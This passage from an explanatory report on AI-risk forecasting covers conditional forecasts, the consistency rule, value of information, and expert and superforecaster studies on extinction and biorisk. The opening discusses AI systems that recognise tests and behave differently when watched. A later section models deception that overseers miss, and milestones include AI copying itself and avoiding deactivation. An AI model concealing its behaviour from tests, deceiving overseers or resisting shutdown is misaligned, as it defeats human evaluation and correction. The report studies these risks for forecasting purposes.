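Concealment would break the first of these assumptions. If a system recognises test queries, its elicitation probabilities will be low on all of them, and the fitted line will predict only how it behaves under observation, at any scale. Developers can make test queries harder to recognise by taking them from real use, which Jones and colleagues suggest as a way to keep the test representative. Under Santos-Grueiro's limit, the less a system can tell whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour in tests can differ on average from its behaviour elsewhere.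 But a system could behave differently on one task in 10,000 and still be well within that limit, and those may be the tasks that the forecast is about.

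## Conditional forecasts as an alternative to a full risk model

Probabilistic inversion needs a risk model to connect observable events to the quantity of interest. An analyst who doesn't trust any of the available models can ask forecasters to make the connection themselves. The analyst picks a near-term milestone, such as a finding that AI systems can copy themselves and resist shutdown. Forecasters then estimate how likely a distant outcome, such as human extinction, would be if the milestone occurred, and how likely it would be if the milestone did not occur. Each answer is a *conditional forecast*, a probability estimated on the assumption that some other event does or does not happen.

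### The consistency rule

Let C be the milestone and U the distant outcome. A person's probabilities should satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U given not C)

If the milestone is neither certain nor impossible, any three of these four probabilities determine the fourth. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, the chance of the milestone at 20%, and the risk if the milestone occurs at 30%. Worlds with the milestone then contribute 20% × 30% = 6 percentage points of risk. The remaining 4 points come from worlds without it, which are 80% likely, so the risk in those worlds is 4% ÷ 80% = 5%.

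| | Outcome follows | Outcome does not follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone occurs | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Milestone does not occur | 4% | 76% | 80% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The milestone occurs in 60% of the worlds where the outcome follows (6 out of 10) and in about 15.6% of the others (14 out of 90), so it is about 3.9 times as likely in the first group. With an explicit risk model, the analyst would calculate this ratio from assumptions about how the risk arises. Here it comes directly from the forecaster's answers, which amount to a small risk model with two kinds of world and one observable.

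The analyst can reuse that small model with new forecasts of the milestone. If better-informed forecasters raise the milestone's probability to 35%, Jeffrey's rule gives a risk of 35% × 30% + 65% × 5%, or about 14%. As in an inversion, this assumes that whatever changed the forecast of the milestone did not also change the two conditional probabilities.

The consistency rule also exposes mistakes. A person who puts the risk at 10% and the milestone at 20% cannot consistently put the risk above 50% if the milestone occurs, because 20% of anything above 50% is more than the total risk of 10%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), checked 647 sets of answers this way. They dropped only 13, six because they were still impossible after a request for revision and seven because they implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

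They asked participants only for the risk if the milestone occurs, and calculated the risk if it does not. That calculation can be very sensitive to small changes in the answers when the milestone is likely. Suppose someone gives 10% for the overall risk and 80% for the milestone. An answer of 12% for the risk with the milestone implies 2% without it, while an answer of 11% implies 6%, so rounding by one point triples the result.

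### Value of information

A forecaster should not expect a milestone to move their estimate in a particular direction. In the example, the average of the two conditional answers, weighted by their chances, is the original 10%. The forecaster can still expect the estimate to move, and *value of information* measures how far. It uses relative information, with I(a | b) standing for a change from b to a in the probability of the outcome. The value of information is

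P(C) × I(P(U given C) | P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × I(P(U given not C) | P(U))

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044. The most informative question possible would reveal whether the outcome happens. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, its value would be about 0.325, so the milestone provides about 14% of the maximum. This share is the easiest figure to compare across people, because someone who is already almost sure has little left to learn.

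A milestone that would greatly change the risk estimate can still score badly if it is unlikely. One that would raise the estimated risk from 10% to 90% but has only a 0.5% chance of happening gets less than 3% of the maximum score. The measure also doesn't capture whether the change in belief would affect a decision, which is what decision analysts usually mean by the value of information.

### Sceptics and concerned experts look for common tests

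Rosenberg and colleagues used these measures in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree try to work out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

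The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Several people attributed their changes to outside events. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

Participants also proposed milestones that might settle the disagreement, nearly all of them for 2030. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by then that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, making 121 pairs. The pair with the median share of disagreement removed gave these answers.

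| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe with the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe without it | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

This pair would disagree more if the finding appeared and less if it didn't, because its absence would make the concerned participant less worried. Weighting the two cases by a compromise probability of about 22% for the finding, the researchers calculate an expected reduction in disagreement of 5.35% on a logarithmic measure. They translate this into 1.2 percentage points, but averaging the two gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point, or 4.6%.

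Even this small reduction depends on the pair disagreeing about how likely the milestone is. If both gave it the same probability, the expected gap between their estimates in percentage points would not change unless the estimates might cross, because each would expect their own estimate to stay the same on average. This helps explain why short-run indicators did so little to resolve the dispute in the 2022 tournament, where the most and least concerned participants largely agreed about those indicators.

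The consistency rule also limits how likely a large increase in a low estimate can be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any milestone that would raise it to 1%. Even a well-chosen milestone may leave most of the uncertainty unresolved, because 2030 is a long way from 2100.

The most informative 2030 milestone for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the concerned group, the milestone was at least three of five named alignment researchers halving their estimates of the risk, which provided 2.4% of the maximum information for the median participant. For the sceptics, it was the median estimate among the tournament's superforecasters reaching 5%, which provided about 1.2%. The answers to these questions can be checked, but they are other people's opinions about the same hidden quantities. An analyst who used them as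 observables would need a separate account of what those people had learned.

The group medians also need care, because they combine answers from different people. In a quick version of the METR question, the concerned group's medians were 40% for the finding, 20% for catastrophe with the finding, and 12% for catastrophe without it. One person with those answers would have to put the overall risk of catastrophe at 15.2%. The group's median for the overall risk was 25% at the start and 20% at the end. An analyst should apply the consistency rule to each person's answers before combining them.

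### Which milestones carry information

The collaboration relied on its participants to think of good questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic method, interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change this estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The resulting *conditional tree* shows how the estimate would change along a path of such events.

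The team turned the ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each, and the team used these and other ratings to choose a smaller set for careful forecasts. It compared 13 interview questions with 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the interview questions, because the same superforecasters' quick ratings had helped select many of them, while the team had chosen the platform questions mainly for popularity.

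| Milestone | Average share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.3% |
| AI systems cut many people off from voting, money, movement or the internet (by 2030) | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning passes a set level (by 2030) | 1.7% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power (by 2050) | 1.6% |
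| Most informative platform question: OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence (by mid-2027) | 0.3% |

Superforecasters tended to learn most from concrete harms, while experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic but improbable events, so the question writers sometimes relaxed a threshold or removed a condition to make the event more likely.

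Combining conditions can help when a milestone could imply either higher or lower risk. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why experts thought a warning shot (a harmful incident well short of catastrophe) would make extinction more likely, when it might also frighten governments into action. The top question in the table avoids much of this ambiguity by specifying that the response fails. If that happened, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk would rise about 23-fold.

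With eight respondents, one strong opinion can dominate an average. Every question gave at least one respondent little or no information. All eight had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two studies are not independent. No one has shown that the forecasters will revise their estimates as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions resolve in 2030.

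### When the milestone has already passed

In an earlier study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments.

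The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts for 2028 that assumed AI would match the virologists in the first quarter of 2026. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. When the researchers ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

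The simplest response, replacing 0.3% with 1.5%, would be right for a forecaster who gave both answers and then learned only that AI had reached the milestone. But forecasters also learned that it had arrived years earlier than most of them expected. This could mean that AI was progressing faster than they had thought, which is a reason for more concern, or that the test was easier than they had thought, which is a reason for less. The 1.5% doesn't reflect how they would weigh these explanations, because nobody asked them to suppose that AI would reach the milestone so early.

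Later evidence suggests that forecasters did not simply move to the higher figure. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They began this work after August 2025, when o3 had already reached the milestone, yet the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even under a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The 1.5% figure was therefore a poor guide to what a similar panel would say once the condition held. This doesn't show that anyone failed to update, because the respondents differed from those in the earlier survey and some may not have known about o3's result.

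The second survey also shows a better way to use conditional forecasts. Respondents predicted the result of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete all three core tasks with the internet alone, and 27% with both the internet and language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues then asked respondents for the outbreak risk again. Among the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

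Respondents also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with language models and 5% without. Their median risk estimate was 0.7%, roughly double the earlier figure. A success rate in practical work is probably better evidence about the danger than a score on a written test, though it doesn't measure whether anyone would try to cause an outbreak. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for current ones.

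Once a milestone has passed, the old conditional forecast is mainly useful as a record of how much people thought the milestone would matter. The analyst should ask forecasters to estimate the risk again and choose a new milestone whose result is still unknown. Forecasts that depend on safeguards may stay useful for longer. In the first biological study, the median expert's estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.

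### What the method gains and loses compared with inversion

Conditional forecasts let people use knowledge that no modeller has written down. A virologist can say how worrying a test result would be without accepting a particular formula for how laboratory skills lead to epidemics. They also avoid the errors in parameter estimates that come from using a wrong model.

But P(U given C) is again a judgment about something distant or hidden, so it has the same weaknesses as other direct questions. The milestone forecast will be scored by 2030, but the conditional forecast can be scored only if the milestone occurs and someone later observes whether the outcome follows, which nobody could do for extinction.

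The word "conditional" can mislead people. Suppose the milestone is a new law requiring safety measures. A forecaster might estimate how much the law would reduce risk with everything else unchanged, or estimate the risk in the sort of world that would pass such a law, perhaps one where AI had already frightened legislators. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants used the second reading. The consistency rule requires that reading, but it makes the answer a poor guide to whether the law is a good idea.

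Forecasters who agree on what an event means can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Five concerned participants would raise their risk estimate by 5 to 20 points if METR found the dangerous capabilities, while one would cut it from 60% to 3%. Participants who would become less worried gave reasons such as the value of effective testing or reassurance that such a system had been contained. An explicit risk model would separate the danger of the AI from the quality of the testing, so an analyst could see which one a participant was revising.

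A model is also more useful when there are several milestones to consider at once. Four yes-or-no milestones have 16 possible combinations, and ten have 1,024. Without a model, a forecaster has to judge each combination separately, or the analyst has to assume how the milestones interact. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how their milestones were related, so we can't tell from their results how people would react if several surprising events happened together.

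### Using conditional forecasts within an inversion

An analyst can combine the two methods by using a conditional forecast as one of the constraints in an inversion. If forecasters say that P(U given C) is 30%, the draws in which both the milestone and the outcome occur must have 30% of the total weight of the draws in which the milestone occurs. This constraint is linear in the weights, so the analyst can also use it in the linear programming that finds the limits of an identified set.

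Conditional forecasts that link two near-term observables are especially useful. In the deception model, the forecast of the detected rate r put 70% on r = 1%, but it did not show how to divide that 70% between rare deception that overseers always catch and frequent deception that they mostly miss. Suppose forecasters say that if r turns out to be 1%, there is a 40% chance that the test with planted acts will show d = 10%. This figure is invented, and the example again assumes that overseers catch planted and real acts equally often. Frequent, mostly missed deception then has a probability of 40% of 70%, or 28%. Adding the 10% for frequent deception that overseers always catch brings the probability of frequent deception (q = 10%) to 38%, whereas the forecast of r alone allowed anything from 10% to 80%. The developer could measure both r and the test result for d by counting.

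The same answer can reveal a conflict between forecasts. In this model, d must be 10% if r is 0.1% and 100% if r is 10%, so the overall chance that d is 10% is 20% + 28% = 48%. Forecasters who had separately put that chance at 60% would have contradicted themselves, and the analyst should ask them about it before fitting anything.

The analyst should also set the probability of the condition. Suppose the four worlds start at 25% each and the only constraint is that, if r is 1%, there is a 10% chance that d is 10%. The solution with the least relative information then lowers the probability that r is 1% from 50% to about 41%, although the constraint includes no forecast of r. Adding a forecast of r as a second constraint prevents this.

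The calculation becomes simpler if forecasters judge whole combinations of milestones. McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters for the probability of each of the 16 combinations of four milestones, and for the risk of extinction given each combination. An analyst could treat the combination as a single observable with 16 values and match its distribution in one step, instead of fitting the milestones in turn. The forecasts would also show how the milestones depend on each other, which separate questions about each milestone leave out.

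Conditional forecasts of extinction should constrain the model more loosely than forecasts of events that will soon resolve. If forecasters say 30%, the analyst could allow anything from 20% to 40%. The analyst could also leave the forecast out of the fitting, calculate P(U given C) from the inverted model and compare the result with the forecast. If the model gives 3% and the forecasters say 30%, the forecasters may know of a route to catastrophe that the model omits, or they may have guessed badly. Asking them how the catastrophe would happen would help to distinguish these explanations, and might suggest another observable to forecast.
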